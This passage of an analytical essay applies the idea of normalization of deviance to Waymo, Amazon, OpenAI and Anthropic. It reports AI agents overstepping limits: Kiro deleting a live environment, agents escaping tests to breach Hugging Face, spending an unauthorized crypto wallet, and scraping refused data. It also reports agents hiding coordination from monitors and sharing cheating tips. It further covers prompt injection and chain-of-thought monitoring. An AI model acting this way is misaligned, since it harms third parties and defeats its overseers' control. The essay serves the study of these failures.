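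Rasmussen's point about layered defenses also applies. The engineers could tolerate delayed braking because an operator was watching the road, but operations managers had reduced the number of people watching. The NTSB does not establish whether either group reconsidered its choice in light of the other's.

### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its signals on. Waymo's taxis have no driver, so the original check was the software itself, together with remote workers whom the car could ask for advice. The public record does not show Waymo removing either of these before its cars began to pass buses. Waymo's response was to update the software, and the problem continued:

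- **September 22, 2025:** A Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on October 17.
- **November 5:** Waymo assured the school district in Austin, Texas, that software updates were in place. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district later counted 19 violations, five of them after this assurance.
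- **November 17:** Waymo finished installing a further update on the affected vehicles.
- **November 20:** The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school travel times, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., as Community Impact (2025) reported. Waymo refused.
- **December 10:** Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, for the update it had already installed. By the next day, the district's count had reached 20.
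- **January 12 and 14, 2026:** The district reported two more violations.
- **November 6, 2026:** NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked.

The five violations after November 5 happened in about two weeks, compared with 14 in the earlier part of the school year. The update Waymo had offered as reassurance had not solved the problem.

The best-documented incident, on January 12, happened with the later update in place. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove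 past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind followed it, and nobody was hurt.

In this case the software detected its uncertainty and requested help, and the person who was supposed to prevent a mistake gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no reason for the error, so it is too early to attribute it to complacency. A software update also can't fully fix errors in the advice a person gives the car.

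#### What the fix achieved

NHTSA identified "a large number of reported incidents," most of them after November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing. The filing opens an inquiry and makes no finding of fault. NHTSA has not published its total.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the later period was longer. As a hypothetical example, if there were 20 incidents in the three school months before the update and 21 in the nine school months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. The real rate would also depend on how many cars Waymo was running near schools. Still, a complete remedy should have left few incidents or none.

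Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited, and the period includes the summer vacation.

Waymo has pointed to its wider safety record throughout. In announcing the recall, chief safety officer Mauricio Peña said that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better", according to The Washington Times. Waymo believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), so it declined to suspend service.

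Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and they committed most of the thousands of violations that Austin's schools recorded in the same school year, according to School Bus Fleet. But comparing how safely Waymo's cars and human drivers behave around buses would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes doesn't show which group does better either, because a car could pass many buses illegally before a child stepped out from behind one. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so each of these events was at worst a near miss.

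#### A fault or a changed standard?

A design fault explains most of what is known about the Waymo incidents. Waymo identified a software problem that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. Nobody has produced evidence that its cars once handled buses well and that the company later relaxed its standard. An incomplete repair also explains the repeated incidents without assuming that attitudes at Waymo changed.

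The decision to keep driving near schools looks more like the cycle of accepted risk that Vaughan described at NASA. The law requires the cars to stop every time, but comparing them with human drivers also replaced that standard with one that allows some violations. Anthropic did much the same when it measured auto mode against an average user.

However, Waymo could reasonably argue that suspending its service would put some passengers into cars with human drivers, who also illegally pass school buses. The district wanted the suspension to cover more than eight hours of each school day, which would also have cost the company a good deal of business. The public evidence does not show how much weight Waymo gave to either concern. Records of its internal discussions could show whether staff had come to treat bus violations as routine or sincerely expected each update to end them. Without those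 records, drift remains possible, but an incomplete repair is the better-supported explanation.

Public scrutiny also distinguishes this case from Challenger. Bus cameras recorded violations, the school district counted them, and federal agencies investigated within weeks. People outside Waymo, who had no reason to accept the anomalies, kept raising them with the company, whereas insiders might have learned to overlook them.

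### Coding agents at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*).

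Amazon disputes the explanation. It attributes the outage to "misconfigured access controls" and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected only one service in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions: AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption.

Kiro normally needed two people's approval to push changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. In this case, the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended, and could act without those approvals. Amazon afterward required peer review for access to live systems.

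Amazon's defense and its employees' account are largely compatible, because a person can give an agent too much access and the agent can then choose a destructive action. Both matter for preventing another outage. If any tool could have caused the same damage, as Amazon says, then the company's controls had a general gap. That is more consistent with a check that was never adequate than with one that had eroded.

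There is some evidence of production pressure at Amazon. In *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked adoption. A target like this can lead people to use agents before the controls are ready. The target doesn't prove that anyone relaxed a rule to meet it, and no public source quotes an Amazon manager citing earlier success with Kiro as a reason to relax one.

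One senior AWS employee nevertheless told the Financial Times that AI tools had caused at least two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*. The other incident reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false". If the employee is right, Amazon had an earlier warning, which would strengthen the case for drift. Outsiders can't tell whether the claim is true, because it comes from unnamed employees and Amazon denies it.

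#### The retail outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four incidents of the highest severity in one week. One kept customers from checking out or viewing prices for about six hours. An internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

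*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times and CNBC, reports that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before engineers met to discuss the outages. The two versions alone don't show whether the deletion hid an uncomfortable fact or corrected a draft that overstated AI's role.

Amazon maintains that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, the company says, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

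If this account is accurate, the incident was closer to automation bias than to an agent running out of control. The engineer, who was the check on the agent's advice, missed the error, and then a technical barrier failed to limit the damage. Amazon's account doesn't include how often its engineers had relied on similar advice without trouble, which would help an investigator look for drift.

The sources also disagree about the remedy. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a copy of the Financial Times article, Dave Treadwell, the senior executive in charge of the retail site's technology, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. He also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. Amazon, however, told Fortune that it had not introduced new approval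 requirements. Whatever Amazon finally required, Treadwell thought the existing checks were too weak.

Staff cuts are a serious alternative explanation. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Some engineers blamed the cuts for an increase in incidents, which Amazon disputes. A company with fewer experienced people to review changes could have more outages with or without AI. If managers accepted that risk to lower costs, the failure would be a deliberate trade-off, though nobody has shown that they did.

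Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it supplied no data. It could help settle the question by publishing incident rates for changes made with and without AI assistance, adjusted for the difficulty of the work. For now, the December outage is reasonably good evidence of a missing safeguard, but the cause of the retail outages remains unclear.

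### Rehberger's warning

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has argued that such cases are part of a wider pattern. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, he applies Vaughan's term to a gradual over-reliance on the output of large language models, especially in agents. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as a web page or email. An agent that follows those instructions might send private files to the attacker.

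He argues that language models don't follow instructions reliably, particularly when an attacker is trying to mislead them, but companies still let the models' output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing bad happens, he says, so companies become less careful or drop human review, and eventually they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

Simon Willison, who had shared this worry for some time, drew attention to the essay in December 2025. He asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection while there were no headline-grabbing examples of it causing real economic harm (Willison, 2025).

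Rehberger is right that a record without attacks proves little, just as a year of honest customers would not have prepared the refund shop for fraudsters. Attackers also have more reason to look for weaknesses as agents gain access to more valuable systems.

His explanation for why companies trust agents is harder to establish. Companies may grant more access because nothing has gone wrong, or because the models have improved, competitors are moving faster or employees are tired of approving harmless actions. Some of these are good reasons. By mid-2026, many Claude Code users had written broad standing permissions, which fits his prediction but doesn't show which reason mattered most.

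The essay also stretches Vaughan's concept. Like other retellings, it presents deviance as a departure from proper behavior or rules. More importantly, normalization requires an earlier standard. A company that gave its first agent broad access without requiring review had inadequate security from the start. It may be in as much danger as a company that relaxed its standards, but advice to return to an earlier standard would be useless to it.

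#### Did 2026 bear him out?

Amazon's experience partly supports Rehberger. According to its own internal account, its retail division was using AI in ways that still lacked complete safeguards, and AWS made peer review mandatory only after an outage. Both facts fit his picture of companies trusting AI before they have good reason to. But neither case involved an attacker, so they don't test his prediction about prompt injection. The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, concerns a laboratory's own agents, so it belongs with the evidence on laboratories.

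AWS's response also suggests that organizations don't always need a catastrophe to restore a check, contrary to the most pessimistic answer to Willison's question. The company tightened its rules after an interruption to a cost-tracking service that, by its own account, prompted no customer inquiries. However, an outage is easy to notice, and it is clear who is responsible for fixing it. A prompt injection that copies customer records may produce no visible failure, so the company could go on treating the agent as safe.

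### Verdicts

The evidence in these cases is uneven, since only the Uber crash has a completed official investigation. All of the cases, like Rasmussen's four disasters, drew attention because something went wrong.

| Case | Possible sign of drift | Strongest rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Supervisors rarely enforced the rules on attention. | Uber chose to expand testing with one operator per car and had no proper safety management. | Partly drift, but mainly a weak check that a deliberate decision made weaker |
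| Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026 | Service continued despite repeated violations, with human drivers as the benchmark. | The software fix was incomplete, and a remote worker made an error. | Mainly a design fault; drift is unproven |
| AWS outage, December 2025 | An agent bypassed the usual two approvals. | Peer review was not yet mandatory for access to live systems. | A check that was never adequate |
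| Amazon retail outages, March 2026 | AI use spread before safeguards were ready. | Staff cuts or ordinary engineering errors caused the incidents. | Undetermined |
| Rehberger's wider claim | Users and companies are giving agents broader permissions. | Models have improved, and many companies never had a stricter standard. | Plausible, but these cases do not test the attack he fears |

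## Do AI laboratories drift too?

Most organizations that use an AI agent can't inspect how its developer trained it, so they rely on the developer to have tested it properly. If developers grow tolerant of warning signs, their customers inherit the risk. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that frontier laboratories, the few companies that build the most capable models, are structurally prone to this tolerance.

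### The argument from past disasters

Barkett and colleagues compare the laboratories with the organizations behind three disasters: Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. At Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, operators had spent years improvising workarounds for minor faults, and these became standard practice. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing expanded the authority of a flight-control program and let it depend on a single sensor. Assessments found each change acceptable, but the program later caused two crashes. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

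From these cases the paper draws four conditions, and it finds all of them at frontier laboratories:

- Production pressure. The companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so a safety test that might delay a release looks like an obstacle.
- False assurance from success. When a model passes its tests and causes no catastrophe after release, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound.
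- Structural secrecy. Safety teams, product teams and executives work apart and have different incentives, so a warning may never influence the decision to release a model.
- Weakened independent oversight. The laboratories write their own safety policies, run the tests those policies require and judge the results.

Barkett and colleagues think a laboratory could complete all its safety processes and still drift, because the drift would happen inside those processes. They also consider the laboratories less experienced than predecessors such as Boeing, which had built 737s for five decades. No frontier laboratory is much more than ten years old.

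The evidence for the four conditions is uneven. Laboratories clearly do largely police themselves, but oversight can only weaken if it was once stronger, and the paper itself calls the governance of AI "embryonic by historical standards". That describes oversight that was never adequate, as at Amazon. Competitive pressure is also plausible, but the paper also asserts that people at the laboratories who urge caution now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. It cites four works for this, three of them from 2018 or earlier, years before ChatGPT started the present race. Its evidence for structural secrecy is that safety researchers resigned and complained publicly that products came first, but their complaints could equally mean that executives heard the warnings and disagreed.

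Barkett and colleagues write that they cannot offer conclusive evidence of drift, because the full record of this kind of failure exists only after the disaster. An engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is an anomaly. They concede that AI developers know far more about their own risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and that the paper partly conflates companies with states. Most importantly, they admit that the resignations and the rewritten safety policies are "also consistent with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions".

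### Eight weeks at OpenAI

A serious incident at OpenAI became public shortly before the paper appeared. In the spring and summer of 2026, the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It switched off many of the safeguards in its customer products to measure the models' full ability, and relied on keeping the agents isolated. In July, some agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

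What people at the company knew, and when, comes mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging unauthorized messages and cases of disallowed internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
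| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system. They take it offline, rebuild it and block the weaknesses they know of. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI notices. |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity starts an investigation. |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face and then the public. |

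Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

#### A tolerated anomaly

The decision of June 27 looks most like normalization. An alert arrived, responders correctly identified its source, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue. NASA's engineers did much the same when they first found an eroded O-ring. OpenAI hasn't explained the reasoning, but familiarity may have played a part. AI developers have known for a decade about reward hacking, in which models earn credit for a task in ways nobody intended. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Someone who found agents cheating on a test could easily have treated it as a known problem.

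However, Vaughan described a cycle that repeated for years, and the public record at OpenAI contains only one clear acceptance. The restart on July 7 doesn't fit her pattern well either. The responders had treated the July 5 compromise as serious and repaired what they found. Their mistake was closer to Waymo's with the school buses, because they thought an incomplete repair was complete.

#### Information that stopped short

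There is better evidence that the people who needed the information didn't have it. The internal team had seen the messages in May, and by June 27 the responders knew of them too. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the agents had set up a message board, or understand what their communication meant. They approved a repair for a compromised system without understanding that agents were working together to get around its limits.

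OpenAI's technical report gives a reason that closely matches structural secrecy. Agents' misbehavior did not always fit the company's existing categories of safety or security incident, and recognizing it could take several specialist teams. A security engineer might see only unusual network traffic where an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, would see agents ignoring their instructions.

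This account also suits OpenAI, because it protects senior people from the accusation that they knew and carried on. Nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, so better evidence may emerge.

#### A hazard nobody understood

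OpenAI says that the broader implications of the agents' behavior "were not yet understood" in early July. It is believable that OpenAI did not foresee the scale of what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Even one of the investigators, who studies such risks professionally, titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

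METR had already reported similar behavior in May 2026. Its report covered 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping test environments and some by hiding what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI was one of four companies that had contributed models and private information to the report. OpenAI's staff could not have predicted an attack by 700 agents, but in late June they had good reason to stop the evaluation and find out more.

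#### A missing monitor

OpenAI's account also reveals a simpler failure, which is that the company was not running its existing monitoring software on these evaluations. The software reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and looks for signs of misconduct. It already covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that estimate may be too favorable because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this investigation.

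The missing monitor and the failure to pass on information explain most of the incident. The on-call decision may have been an early case of normalization. But one tolerated alert, followed eight days later by a forceful response, is weak evidence that the whole company had come to accept such behavior.

### OpenAI's new rules and the outside inquiry

OpenAI described its own failure differently in two documents published on the same day. Its public summary says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have". The difference matters because behavior is deviant only if it departs from a standard. The summary's wording implies that staff fell short of one, but the report's wording leaves open the possibility that they had no rule for when to stop. The remedies OpenAI chose suggest that its rules were at least unclear.

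The company is now specifying which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

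The new 30-minute rule requires a good reason to continue after a severe alert, whereas on June 27 the evaluation continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The rule only helps if the monitoring software detects the danger and rates it as severe, and nobody has reported what rating the June 27 alert would have received.

A monitor that reads the chain of thought would have caught the July agents, but it may catch fewer of their successors. Within two weeks of the report, OpenAI was rolling out Astra, its next major model. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's own evaluations found a substantial decline in how much Astra's chain of thought reveals about potential misbehavior. OpenAI disclosed this decline rather than hiding it.

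The outside investigators could not determine what had gone wrong inside OpenAI. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at the company's offices. They studied the agents' behavior, mostly from July 7 to July 13. Their inquiry excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its planned remedies, so no independent investigator has reported on what happened to the team's observation in May or why the on-call staff decided as they did in June.

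METR took no payment, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to run its analysis. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, and METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. The investigators also disclose that they were aware that if they were too harsh, other companies might refuse to let outsiders in. They stand by their findings, which concern the agents. The NTSB doesn't face this difficulty when it investigates plane crashes, because it doesn't need the airline's permission to return.

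### Do the later cases repeat the pattern?

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that the company found or disclosed them only months later. OpenAI added four that week, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access.

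These cases repeat the failure to detect anomalies but not the decision to tolerate them, because people can't come to accept an anomaly they haven't seen. OpenAI widened its monitoring after July, and a company that searches its old logs for the first time will naturally find old incidents, so the long delays don't show that it was still missing incidents in the fall. Its most recent case happened on October 6 and was public within ten days, which is much faster, but this is only one case.

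Another weak check in the hospital case was the grader, a second AI model that marked some of the improperly obtained answers wrong and others right. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely, so a model can learn to cheat if its grader misses cheating. OpenAI found that one training run behind the July incident had reinforced the habit of probing for hidden files and testing the limits of tools, so in effect the agents too were learning from violations that had gone unpenalized.

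Another case is more troubling for the organization. Starting in May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a little-visited German wiki for programmers, where they traded tips on cheating in their tests. Outside researchers found the edits in late August. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI says the claim about its lawyers is false.

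If those sources are right, the silence was a deliberate choice by executives to withhold an embarrassing incident. That is neither normalization nor structural secrecy, since Vaughan's term covers only information that goes astray without anyone hiding it. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events and that it was "past time" to define one, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

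OpenAI published its own disclosure standard on September 16. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, can take longer. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These procedures would have helped the team that noticed something in May, though they would help less if the senior leaders were the ones who wanted to wait.

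Anthropic and Meta also announced that summer that their models had broken into real systems during testing. The laboratories may have met the same new hazard at about the same time, or they may all have had the same low standard for isolating agents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that it was "a combination" of faster progress than expected and things the company could have done better.

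### Do safety policies follow the evidence or the competition?

Laboratories publish their safety policies and revise them often. Barkett and colleagues suggest that these revisions can show whether a laboratory is learning or normalizing risk. If it is learning, they would expect revisions to follow new safety information and to refine or strengthen the policy's thresholds. If it is normalizing risk, they would expect revisions to follow competitors' moves, the wording to become more permissive, and the exceptions for competition to become more entrenched. They leave it to others to carry out this test.

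#### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that earlier versions defined levels of capability and the safeguards required at each, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not meet those safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if others did not. It instead provides for a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review.

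Anthropic gave competition as a central reason for the change. In the new policy, it argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while its rivals carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

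By the paper's test, this looks like normalization. The wording became more permissive, and the policy now has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". But Anthropic (2026) also described the revision as learning, saying in its announcement that more than two years of experience had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic reported that the old policy had led to stronger safeguards and had prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. It also reported that the policy had not produced agreement on how dangerous any given model was, and that governments had acted slowly.

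People disagree even about what the old policy promised. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the policy had always allowed for changes if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post at LessWrong replies that employees had never described the commitment as conditional on what others did. If the exception was there from the start, the company relaxed its policy less than its critics think, but if hardly anybody outside understood the exception, the company had been getting credit for a stricter promise than it had made.

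The test has a deeper problem here, because a competitor's conduct can also be safety information. If five companies are about to release equally dangerous models and one pauses, the other four models still pose a danger, so the pause prevents less harm than it would if that company were alone. Anthropic's argument depends on this, and it could be correct. But a company that only wanted to keep up with its rivals could make the same argument.

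The timing of a revision doesn't show whether competition or a safety finding prompted it. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, was the fifth version in nineteen weeks. Laboratories release models and discover new problems so often that nearly any revision will follow both a competitor's move and a safety finding within about a month.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient", and a revision of May 14, 2025, fits that description. It narrowed the range of insiders from whom Anthropic had to protect its models' weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the security standard that included this requirement. The timing suggests production pressure, though the company may also have concluded that the original requirement was unrealistic.

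#### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has moved in a similar direction. The first version, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version instead requires OpenAI to judge the safeguards sufficient. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

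This clause is the kind of provision that Barkett and colleagues associate with normalization, although its conditions make it harder to abuse. A month earlier, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had criticized a company post about its approach to safety. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it tipped OpenAI toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would put the burden of proof on those who oppose a release, as it was put on the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch the night before.

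OpenAI's conduct after July 2026 suggests that it learned from a safety failure. In direct response, it paused part of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold and made monitoring compulsory where there had been none. OpenAI says these measures significantly delayed research. A company can learn from an incident in its daily operations while its written policy still allows exceptions under competitive pressure, so the two documents and the summer's events don't support a single conclusion.

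### Resignations and a delayed release

Barkett and colleagues also want researchers to compare the accounts of former employees. They name three people who left OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, Jan Leike had led its work on aligning future models, and William Saunders later testified before the US Senate. According to the paper, several departing employees describe standards that eroded as successive releases caused no visible harm.

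In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety, and accused them of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Anthropic did not immediately comment, but had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

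Coxon's experience at two companies makes this useful testimony about production pressure. It is weaker evidence of normalization, because people gamble knowingly. If Coxon is right about the leaders of these companies, they resemble the amoral calculators Vaughan expected to find at NASA but did not find. People whose standards have drifted would be unlikely to resign over it, since they would see nothing wrong.

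Agreement among former employees is also weaker evidence than it seems. Barkett and colleagues hope that independent accounts will converge, but many of these people know one another and read the same writers. Those who thought their employer was careful also had less reason to speak in public. The most useful testimony would cover who proposed weakening a particular check, what evidence they gave and who objected.

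Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is evidence against simple drift. On November 30, 2026, the company delayed the model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong".

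The delay followed known incidents of the kind it was meant to prevent, as the learning account predicts. Other motives are possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, and that its shares rose on the news. The delay is also weak evidence about how Anthropic treats ambiguous warnings, like those NASA had when it chose to fly, because by November an AI agent hacking into other companies' systems was a clear warning to anyone in the industry.

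Anthropic also plans to publish a policy on the pace of its research by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the policy specifies what evidence would make the company slow down, and whether that would change when a competitor speeds up, outsiders can apply the paper's test to later revisions with much less guesswork.

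## What organizational signals come before drift, and how well do they predict it?

Published safety policies change only a few times a year, so drift in an organization's everyday practice should show up sooner in ordinary records such as alert logs, deadlines and staffing figures. NASA left detailed records of this kind from the years before it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and many of the people who wrote them knew what had happened to Challenger.

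### How foam became a maintenance problem

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing and Columbia broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

NASA's design rules had barred the tank from shedding dangerous debris, because parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so delicate that a light press of a thumbnail could mark them. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight. Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramp, a hand-shaped wedge of foam where the tank joined the shuttle. At first NASA classed such losses as in-flight anomalies, which someone had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. Its treatment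 of foam changed gradually:

| Date | Event | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | The ramp loses foam for the first known time. | NASA declares an anomaly, then closes it after repairing the heat shield but not the cause. |
| January 1992 | Foam comes off another part of the tank. | For the first time, the next shuttle flies before NASA has closed the anomaly. |
| June 1992 | Ramp foam leaves the largest area of tile damage so far. | One office calls it an "accepted flight risk", and another says it is not a safety issue. |
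| 1993 | Two more flights lose foam. | Reviewers label the debris "in-family", meaning within their experience. |
| October 2002 | Ramp foam gouges a booster. | Managers decline to declare an anomaly and assign an "action" to investigate. |

The report on why the foam had come off was due on December 5, 2002, although the next shuttle was to launch on November 10. Managers later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight, so two shuttles would fly before the report was due.

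According to a slide at the review for the first of those flights, lost foam had not endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. The office left out three known losses and included the right-hand ramp, where no one had ever seen foam come off. The Board put the true rate at about one loss in ten flights. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was 19 percent, compared with about 2 percent under the office's estimate.

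### Proving the need for pictures

The day after Columbia's launch, photo analysts who had seen the foam strike on film sought outside help to photograph the shuttle in orbit. Engineers assessing the damage also asked for images, partly through informal channels. On January 22 Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, asked a military contact to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. She never asked the engineers analyzing the strike. NASA withdrew its request within 90 minutes of making it.

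The engineers then discussed whether they had a "mandatory need" for pictures. When the Board asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. They needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but they had to show it was bad before they could get them. After a debris strike in 1988, mission control had simply asked the crew to inspect their shuttle with a camera.

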